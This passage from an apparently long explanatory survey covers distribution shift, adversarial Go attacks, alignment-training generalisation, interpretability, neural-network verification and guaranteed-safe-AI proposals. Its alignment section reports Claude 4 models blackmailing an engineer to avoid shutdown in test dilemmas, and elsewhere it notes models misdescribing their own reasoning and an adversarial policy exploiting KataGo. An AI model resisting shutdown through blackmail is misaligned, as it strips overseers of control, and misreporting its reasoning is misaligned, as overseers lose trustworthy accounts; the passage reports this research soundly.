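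All three models seemed excellent. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of places were valid, and 97% of those from the first model were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues then forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one from which the destination could still be reached. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

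| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per step | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Varied shortest | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The first model's training routes averaged roughly 40 steps. With a 1% chance of a forced turn at each step, about a third of routes that long would include at least one. About a third of the model's routes failed, so a single forced turn off the shortest route was apparently often enough to cause failure.

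MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* spread a simpler version, in which closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67% and detours made all the models fail. The experiment forced turns rather than closing streets, and the model trained on random routes was unaffected at 1%. That model differed from the one trained on near-shortest routes mainly in its data. Both had 1.5 billion parameters, and the second had learned from 31 million routes, but those routes gave it almost no practice at recovering from a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced unusual moves, while one trained on artificially generated games continued to play almost perfectly.

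They also tried to draw the map that each model seemed to be using. Even the map for the model trained on random routes included streets that ran in impossible directions or needed flyovers to cross other streets. They concluded that this model was very far from recovering the real street map.

In a follow-up, *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) overturned that conclusion for this one model by examining the numbers inside the network instead of its routes. They could read off the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they altered the numbers to represent a different intersection, the model chose a correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 trials. The network did contain a good map, but it made errors when it lost track of the taxi's position, because its internal signal for that position became weak and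 signals for other intersections interfered.

This happened mostly in situations that training had almost never produced. Training rides typically began 9 moves from the destination, while the rides used to draw the strange map began 32 moves away. States in which the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go made up 0.1% of the training distribution but 5.4% of the test distribution, a 54-fold increase, compared with a thousandfold one in the wet-floor example. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the position signal, the success rate under heavy detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, so losing track of position explains some of the failures but probably not all of them.

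The model trained on shortest routes did lack a map. The same method could reliably read the position for only 12.7% of intersections. A passenger couldn't tell a wrong turn caused by a missing map from one caused by losing track of the position, but an engineer would treat them differently. The first model needs different data altogether, while the third may only need longer rides.

### Opponents and partners who respond

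Deploying a learned policy can change how other agents behave, so the policy can cause its own distribution shift. Suppose a trip along either of two corridors takes 60 seconds plus one second for each robot using that corridor. Records show 80 robots in the first corridor and 20 in the second, so the trips take 140 and 80 seconds. A policy trained on these records correctly learns to prefer the second corridor. If the owner installs it on all 100 robots, they all go that way, and the trip takes 160 seconds while the first corridor is empty. The owner can't use the bound by Ben-David and colleagues to predict this beforehand, because it compares two fixed settings, and the second doesn't exist until the policy is in use.

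Opponents can do more damage, because they can look for situations where a policy fails. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play and is far stronger than any person. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could easily beat the attacker. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo misjudged the danger until it was too late to save the stones. A skilled human player learned the trick and used it to beat strong programs without a computer's help.

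Self-play had produced few such rings, so KataGo's record against normal opponents did not reveal the weakness. An opponent who has found a fault that shows up once in 10,000 ordinary games can trigger it in nearly every game.

KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence along with two others, repeated rounds of training against new attackers and a different type of network. The defences worked against known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. These results are two years old and current programs may be harder to beat, but the failures show how difficult the repair is even in a game with fixed rules, unlimited practice and a clear winner.

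Unfamiliar partners are a milder test than hostile opponents. Melting Pot, which Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a set of more than 80 test scenarios for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Each scenario puts trained agents in a small simulated world they know, with other agents they did not meet in training. Agents that scored well in training often did much worse in these scenarios, because they had adapted to the particular partners they trained with.

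The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, carried this idea over to language-model agents. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe the design. The agents talked their way through five kinds of social situation:

- agreeing on a pub;
- haggling over a price;
- forming a state;
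- organising workers to act together;
- taking part in a reality show.

Entrants wrote only the code around the language model, so they couldn't gain an advantage by paying for a better model. They could practise on published scenarios, but the organisers judged them on others they hadn't seen. In "resident" tests, copies of the entrant's agent made up most of the group. These tests showed whether a cooperative group could cope with a few outsiders who behaved differently. In "visitor" tests, the agent was in the minority and had to work out how the others did things.

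Smith and colleagues report that some agents negotiated moderately well but struggled when success depended on persuading others or enforcing a norm. Those agents used models from 2024, and the Gemma 4 teams that chose their goals well without talking suggest that newer models anticipate others better. But the contest's background players followed recognisable human patterns, such as stubbornness or cooperating only if others did. Nobody had trained them to exploit the entrants in the way that Wang and colleagues trained their attacker, so even a high score would have been weak evidence of safety among agents with opposed interests.

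### Does alignment training carry over?

Developers also train language models to behave as intended, for instance not to deceive people or resist being switched off. This alignment training can't cover every situation, so it is useful only if it generalises.

Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to a gap in the models' safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary conversations, and the good behaviour it taught did not fully carry over to the dilemmas, where the models acted alone with tools such as email.

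Researchers tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, which had acted harmfully in an average of 22% of runs across three kinds of dilemma. The obvious remedy, training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an assistant behaved well, lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

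Three million tokens of much less similar examples had the same effect as 85 million tokens of the close imitations. In the less similar examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, without using tools or being in danger itself. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for it.

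The advice also produced a better overall result in a separate automated audit of misbehaviour. The researchers had less confidence in training on imitations of the test, because it can improve the test score without improving behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such imitations, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training, so its low test score was no longer a good guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

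Other results support some optimism. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten measurable faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods still worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, judges that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads research on the inner workings of Anthropic's models, and wrote seven months after Kutasov and colleagues. The two accounts are compatible, because most of the training sets that Kutasov and colleagues compared carried over less well than the best one, and they checked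 the result against tests that Anthropic had thought to build. Lindsey's judgement covers a wider range of efforts, but it is an expert's summary and not an experiment. Developers can expect some training to generalise well, but they can't assume that a particular training set will do so without testing the model on situations unlike those in the set.

### Broad training and models of the world

Learned systems now handle many shifts that once made them fail. For example, renaming the blocks in a planning problem now lowers the best language models' scores only slightly. Training on a very broad range of material makes many kinds of case familiar that would otherwise be new. The taxi model trained on random routes is a small-scale example, since its training data included turns like those in a detour, which a model trained only on shortest routes would not have seen.

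Two theorems limit how far a sceptic can explain an agent's ability to adapt as matching surface patterns from broad training. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions under a large set of changes to its environment, without retraining, must have learned an approximate causal model. Such a model describes which things affect which others and how strongly. The closer the agent's decisions are to the best possible, the more accurate the model must be.

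The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The treatment cures some conditions and has side effects, so symptoms no longer indicate the same conditions as on the old ward. A doctor who had only memorised which symptoms go with which diagnoses would make mistakes. To decide well on this ward and every other altered ward, a doctor or a medical program must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms influence each other.

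Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that can pursue many different goals in one environment. The proof shows how to extract the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot will push a sticky door 100 times and can bet either that the door will open at most *k* times or that it will open more often. If a competent robot switches bets at about *k* = 70 as *k* increases, an observer can infer that the door probably opens about 70% of the time, even though the robot never states that figure.

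In the theorem, *P* is the true probability that an action has a certain result, and *P̂* is the estimate from the agent's choices. The agent can handle goals with up to *n* steps in sequence, and its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, with *P* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.22 of the truth if *n* = 11 and within 0.07 if *n* = 101. Agents that succeed at longer tasks must therefore have more accurate models. A second theorem in the paper shows that an agent that cares only about the next moment needs no model.

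Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model of the environment as long as the agents did well on average.

These are strong results about what adaptation requires, but they don't show that any existing system adapts well enough for the theorems to apply. They also depend on simplifying assumptions. In the 2024 theorem, the agent knows which change has occurred, and its decisions don't affect the environment. In the 2025 theorem, the environment is finite and fully visible to the agent, and its rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that see only part of their environment.

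The formula also allows an agent to miss rare events such as the wet floor. If an event has a probability of 1 in 10,000, then with *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1 the permitted error is about 0.0015, which is 15 times the probability itself. An agent could be highly competent at sequences of a hundred steps and still have a model that treats the event as impossible. Having a model also doesn't ensure that the agent will use it properly, as the taxi that lost its place on a good map shows.

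The 2024 theorem implies that because robust adaptation requires causal knowledge, it is impossible when the causes can't be inferred from the training data. For example, records of symptoms and diagnoses can be equally consistent with opposite assumptions about what causes what, and a million more such records won't show which is right. Someone has to intervene or collect data from places where conditions differ.

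### When a designed system's model is wrong

Designed systems also fail when the world differs from their models. For example, the robot arm's blocks collided, and the BDI robot had no plan for the kitchen route.

A designed system's failures are easier to foresee when they come from assumptions that somebody has written down. Suppose a designed delivery robot starts to brake half a metre before a turning. The program contains that number, and an engineer preparing to install the robot in a hospital can find it and ask whether it suits every floor. A learned policy has no such number to look up, because its braking depends on thousands of weights that also affect its other behaviour.

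A written model is much less help with conditions its designers left out. If nobody thought of wet floors, the program has no line about them, and an engineer can read every line without being reminded of them. The designed robot would then pass every test and still skid on a wet floor, just as the learned one did. Larger programs are also harder to check. A person can check twenty plans one by one, but would struggle with the tangled warehouse program that coding agents wrote for Eder and colleagues.

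Designed systems have a clearer advantage in that some of their failures are easier to detect. When no plan applies, a BDI interpreter can report that and stop. A trained policy outputs an action for every input and doesn't flag unfamiliar ones unless its developers have added a detector. The advantage disappears when the designed system has a false belief. If a robot's laser scanner fails to detect a glass door, the robot will record the corridor as clear and drive into the glass without warning.

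Stopping also helps only if someone can take over. In the collection by Endriss and colleagues, Gini considered making people the final decision-makers when an AI system can't be trusted, but noted that people are bad at attending to many things at once. A single robot can safely stop and call for help, but if a flood closes the basement and two hundred robots do so in the same hour, they may block the corridors that the staff need.

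Hand-written and learned systems probably differ most in how reliably they can be repaired. An engineer who adds a kitchen plan knows which situations it will affect, because its conditions are written into it, and can expect it to work whenever those conditions hold. KataGo's developers trained it on thousands of examples of the ring, but attackers found new versions of it. Rules can also interact badly, but often in predictable ways, as the two booksellers' pricing programs did.

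Researchers could fairly test how well engineers predict failures by giving them a designed robot and a learned one, describing a new building, and asking them to list each robot's likely failures before it goes in. The learned robot might well fail less often overall, because broad training can cover situations that no programmer thought of. A hospital choosing between them would want to know how often each robot fails and how many of those failures the engineers had listed.

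## Understanding and verifying a learned system

A hospital choosing a robot can base its trust on a record of the robot's performance, an understanding of how its policy works, or a proof that the policy meets a specification. These support very different conclusions when conditions change.

A system's track record supports predictions about similar conditions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, and concludes that the failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same conditions. By the standard applied to the 3,000 test deliveries, we can say only that the rate is probably below three per million miles. Conditions may well change, because human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them.

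Understanding how a learned system works can help engineers predict what it will do in new conditions. If they know that a delivery robot times its braking by speed alone, they can predict that it will skid on a wet floor, even if it has only driven on dry ones. But if their explanation leaves out part of what the policy does, they may confidently make a wrong prediction.

A proof covers every case in its model, tested or not. It covers slippery floors only if the model allows for them. If the model assumes dry floors, the proof is still mathematically correct but guarantees nothing on a wet floor.

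### Reading what a network has learned

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent and how the network uses them. Their simplest tool is a probe, a small program that learns to predict some fact from those numbers. Beckmann and colleagues used probes to find a representation of the taxi's position inside the network trained on random routes.

A successful probe shows the information is present, but the network may not use it. For example, some networks trained on valid plans distinguished legal from illegal actions internally, but their output probabilities did not. Researchers therefore also test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning it describes what produces the output. They change the part of the network that the explanation identifies and check whether the output changes as predicted. The taxi network's output did so when Beckmann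 and colleagues altered its stored position.

Language models are harder to interpret, partly because a single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things. To address this, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a second network to re-express the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as a combination of "features". Only a few of the 30 million features are active at once, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas.

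One of their tests asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model correctly answered Austin, but it might have done so in either of two ways. It might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, or it might have worked out the state first and then the capital. The researchers investigated in three steps:

1. They traced which features had increased the activity of which others. The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for state capitals to produce "Austin". There was also a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to be doing some of both.
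2. They recorded the features for California while the model answered a similar question about Oakland.
3. They went back to the Dallas question, suppressed the Texas features and put the California ones in their place. The model now answered Sacramento.

A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced Sacramento, so this is strong evidence that the intermediate step was real for this one question. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The second network reproduced the original's activity imperfectly, and the method did not explain why the model attended to some words and not others.

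The same study traced how the model added 36 and 59. One group of features approximated the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. More generally, models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what they do.

Findings like these help engineers predict and repair particular behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence that a model will never do something. If researchers can explain a model's responses to a quarter of the prompts they try and find no sign of deception there, a mechanism for deception could still affect its responses to the rest.

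### Interval bounds

To show that a network never does something, a proof has to cover every possible input, and there are infinitely many between any two test cases. Interval bounds achieve this by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a robot has a tiny network that reads two sensor values, *a* and *b*, and the robot brakes whenever the output *y* is above zero:

*y* = ReLU(*a* − *b*) − 3 · ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1).

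ReLU is a standard component of neural networks. It leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Near a turning, *a* is always between 0.4 and 0.9 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.2. To find out whether the robot always brakes there, a verifier can calculate as follows:

1. *a* − *b* is at least 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and at most 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Both numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves the range as it is.
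2. *a* + *b* − 1 is between −0.5 and 0.1. ReLU turns this into a range from 0 to 0.1.
3. The lowest possible *y* is therefore 0.2 − 3 × 0.1 = −0.1.

The true minimum of *y* is 0.2, so *y* is always above zero, but the resulting bound, *y* ≥ −0.1, is too low to prove it. The bound combines the smallest value of one term, which needs *a* = 0.4, with the largest value of the other, which needs *a* = 0.9, and no single input produces both.

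Splitting the range of *a* at 0.6 solves the problem:

| Range of *a* | *a* − *b* | *a* + *b* − 1 | Lowest possible *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.5 | −0.5 to −0.2, which ReLU turns into 0 | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.8 | −0.3 to 0.1, which ReLU turns into 0 to 0.1 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |

Both lower bounds are above zero, so the robot brakes for every input in the range.

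One split was enough here, but larger networks can need a huge number. A verifier can also split on whether each ReLU receives a positive or a negative number. With 300 ReLUs, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle to verifying networks. Good verifiers therefore tighten the bounds as far as they can and split only when they have to.

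### From aircraft advice to image recognition

The best-known early success involved ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its designers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, then explored replacing it with 45 small networks that took up less than 3 MB. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. It scored five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Testers had run an earlier version of the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice for inputs that fell between those tested.

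Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). For example, they proved that none of the 42 relevant networks would ever output the advice "clear of conflict" when an intruder was directly ahead. Other properties were much harder to check. Proving one of them for 41 networks took about 110 hours in total, and the verifier ran out of time on another four.

The verifier also found an input that made one network break a rule about which advice could follow "weak left". A different property failed in 35 networks, but the error was in the specification. The networks' behaviour was acceptable because they had a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice.

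Verifiers have improved greatly since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question. The tools proved that the property held in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. The table shows how the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did on six sets of questions.

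| Network | Parameters | Property | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone remains stable | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is suitable | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes in brightness don't change the label | 123 of 200 |
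| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Tiny changes in brightness don't change the label | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to selected pixels don't change the label | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers were about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16 but much harder to verify, partly because they use more complicated operations than ReLUs. Some of the VGG-16 questions were also easy, because only one pixel could change.

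None of these networks is remotely like a modern language model, and the properties proved are modest. The sentence classifier comes closest to handling language, but a language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which the small classifier then labels, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a machine. The proof covers only the classifier, and only within a box drawn around the numbers for the rewordings that researchers generated, so other rewordings may fall outside it.

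Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One such network in the competition labelled 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% that tiny changes to the photograph would not alter the label. For a similar network trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

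Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers recorded 94 results from one leading tool, NeuralSAT, and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 transformer properties held, but a program that always gave that answer would have scored just as well, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the properties, had removed nearly all those with known counterexamples.

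A verifier is easier to trust if it produces a proof that a separate program can check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* and proved it sound. A subtler problem is that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a network that passes verification by a tiny margin may fail when it runs.

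In 2020, Subramanian Ramamoorthy of the self-driving company FiveAI said that machine learning could not be verified well enough for cars to rely on it entirely, according to *The UK Multi-Agent Systems Symposium*. That still seems true of the large networks that interpret a car's camera images.

### Checking several agents at once

Agents that each work as designed can still cause a disaster together. In an interview with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2020), Michael Wooldridge gave the example of the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading markets lost billions of dollars in a few minutes.

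Model checking can detect some problems of this kind beforehand. A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach and tests whether a property holds. Suppose robots A and B, from different companies, are at opposite ends of a corridor one robot wide, each with a parcel for the other end. At each step, each robot either enters or waits. If only one enters, it gets across before the next step. If both enter, they jam permanently.

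An ordinary model checker would correctly report that a jam is possible, but this is not very informative, because whether one happens depends on what the robots choose to do. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997, can express what particular agents can guarantee. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in A have a strategy that makes φ true whatever the other agents do. G means "always", F means "eventually" and ¬ means "not".

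| ATL formula | Meaning | True? |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ¬jam | A alone can ensure that they never jam | Yes, by waiting until B has crossed |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F delivered_A | A alone can ensure that its parcel arrives | No, because B might always enter at the same time |
| ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ F (delivered_A ∧ delivered_B) | Together they can ensure that both parcels arrive | Yes, by taking turns |

The second formula is false only because ATL considers everything B could do, including ruining its own delivery. Rational verification, which Wooldridge and others developed, instead checks whether a property holds in equilibrium, given each agent's goals. Suppose each robot's only goal is to deliver its own parcel, and each can see what the other has done and does not choose at random. A jam can't happen in equilibrium, because either robot would have done better to wait one step, let the other across and then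 go. The robots also can't both wait forever, because either could deliver its parcel by entering while the other waits. Both parcels therefore arrive in every equilibrium.

Real robots could still jam despite this conclusion, because A goes first in some equilibria and B goes first in others. If each company programs its robot to go first, the robots will jam, just as Monica and Gary end up at different events when they follow different equilibria. The result is useful if the companies agree on a right of way, or if someone can show that the robots will settle into an equilibrium, which learned policies may never do.

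The time all these checks take grows quickly with the number of agents, as the number of joint moves does in path finding. If each robot can be in 20 places, ten robots have about 10 trillion possible arrangements. Checking an ATL formula takes time roughly proportional to the size of the model containing these arrangements, so the exponential growth comes from the model. Rational verification is harder still, with a worst-case time that is doubly exponential in the size of the system's description when goals are written in the usual temporal logic. And if agents see only part of their surroundings but remember everything they have seen, no algorithm can settle every ATL question.

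A general argument about a designed procedure can avoid this growth. For example, PIBT always finds a legal step for any number of robots, because every robot can stay where it is, so nobody has to list the arrangements. Such an argument is much harder to find for a learned policy, because its behaviour doesn't follow from a rule that someone can state. A verifier has to bound the network's output at each step and use the result as the range of inputs for the next, so the bounds tend to loosen over time. The tool CORA does this for a network that controls a car and has to keep a safe distance for some period.

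### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, proposed extending proofs from small networks to powerful AI systems that act in the world. They compared AI with bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better engineering theory brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. They argued that testing alone could not make AI similarly reliable. Users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although testers had examined it for months.

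A "guaranteed safe" system would have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal methods to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one estimate Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions.

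Dickson thinks the most worrying threats are far too complicated to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, a verifier would need to predict its effect on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and estimates the gap at something like a thousand years of progress. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to define harm. A genuine photograph can mislead when it appears out of context, so it is unclear whether a specification against misinformation should forbid it.

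*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It only has to be cautious enough to include whatever really happens. The braking robot shows how this can work. On a level floor, a robot moving at speed *v* stops within a distance of

*d* = *v*² / (2μ*g*),

where μ measures the grip between wheels and floor and *g* is 9.8 m/s². A robot moving at 1 m/s that starts to brake half a metre before a turning will stop in time on any floor where μ is at least 0.11, since *d* is then at most 0.46 metres. Nobody needs to measure a particular floor, as long as its grip is above that limit. But caution has a price. To cover soapy floors with a grip of 0.05, the robot would have to slow down to 0.7 m/s everywhere.

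The same response offers several other defences. Developers can prove safety for a short period and then check again, monitor whether the world still matches the model, and accept a limit on the probability of harm when certainty is unattainable. It also notes that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least requires developers to write them down.

These replies are good where physics limits what can happen, but they work much less well when the model has to cover human behaviour. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. A model that treats any reaction to a chatbot's answer as possible would be cautious enough, but then no answer could be proved safe.

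Narrower specifications avoid some of the difficulty. A DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make any sequence on a list of known pathogens is a far more realistic goal than one that provably cannot make anything harmful. It would not protect against a new pathogen, but it would still be worth having.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental. Part of the argument is that even simplified forms of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. This is not very discouraging, because finding the best paths for many robots is at least as hard, and planners still move hundreds of them by accepting good solutions instead of perfect ones. The difficulty of defining harm is more serious, because more computing power doesn't help with it.

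### What became of the programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed these ideas with £59 million, in a programme that Dalrymple directed at first. ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

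The plan has changed a great deal. ARIA cancelled a strand of work on specialised machine learning because, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from that strand into tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the first round continued, and made cybersecurity the main application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events disproved one of the original hypotheses, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

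Nora Ammann, who took over as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to help large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and other designs, and will end in late 2027.

This is a retreat from the most ambitious version of the idea, though ARIA's stated reasons are the speed of AI progress and politics, not the critics' arguments. Software is much easier to verify, because a program's environment is mostly other programs and hardware that people designed. In an earlier US defence project, verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood determined attacks on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. Hatfield-Dodds broadly welcomes verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Because ARIA dropped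 the second round on physical systems, the programme will provide less evidence about whether the original proposal could have worked for them.

### When AI writes the proofs

Most software used to be too much work to prove correct, because the work grew rapidly with the size of the program. AI has already greatly reduced that work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Those results date from September 2025, and models have improved considerably since.

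AI can also write the verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build Vibecheck in two months. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results from it.

An AI that writes proofs doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a small, reliable checker can reject any proof with a mistake in it. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) lists "makes stuff up" as the weakness of language-model agents, which matters much less when a checker examines every step. Dalrymple said in the interview with ARIA that a proof checker is harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because the program has to be correct in all cases.

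The checker can't verify that the specification is the right one. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. AI can help by suggesting cases that a specification has missed, but someone still has to decide what counts as acceptable behaviour for a hospital robot.

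Making proofs easier to produce also helps less with neural networks than with ordinary programs. Daggitt (2026) warned that just writing a network down can crash a proof assistant, the software in which people and AI systems write general proofs. Even networks considered small can have tens of millions of parameters. Better verifiers may need fewer splits, but some questions will probably still require an enormous number.

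One way round this is to extract an ordinary program from the network and verify that program. A speaker in *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool wrote Python code for the method the network seemed to use, and the researchers then proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data. The proof covers only the extracted code, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to run that code instead of the network or prove separately that the two always agree. Addition is a toy example, and nobody has yet extracted a complete, readable program from a large language model.

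## Combining learned parts with formal ones

A hybrid system is one in which learned parts and symbolic or algorithmic parts each do some of the work. Nobody can yet prove much about a large language model, but an engineer can put a designed component beside it and prove something about the combination. AlphaZero's search with a learned evaluation is a hybrid, and so is a fleet of learned policies with a collision rule. Five other designs offer quite different guarantees:

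| Design | Learned part | Formal part | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer and checker | Suggests answers | Tests each answer against written rules | No accepted answer breaks the rules |
| Runtime shield | Chooses actions | Blocks actions that could lead to a forbidden state | No forbidden states, if the model of the surroundings is right |
| Learned auction | Decides who wins and what they pay | Measures what a bidder could gain by lying | Usually only a small average gain from lying |
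| BDI agent with learned parts | Recognises objects, interprets requests or suggests plans | Stores beliefs and selects plans | Depends on which parts are learned |
| Language model as programmer | Writes a planning or game-solving program | Runs the program, tests it or checks a proof about it | Valid plans, and in one system shortest plans |

### A proposer and a checker

Subbarao Kambhampati's group had shown that early language models planned badly when the blocks in a stacking problem had unfamiliar names. The group's *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes a system in which the model suggests possible plans, translates them into formal terms and helps users complete vague requests, while outside programs do all the checking.

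Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the idea on four kinds of scheduling. For a travel itinerary, the loop works as follows:

1. The model receives the user's request with lists of flights, hotels and restaurants, and writes an itinerary in a fixed format.
2. A format checker tests whether a program can read it.
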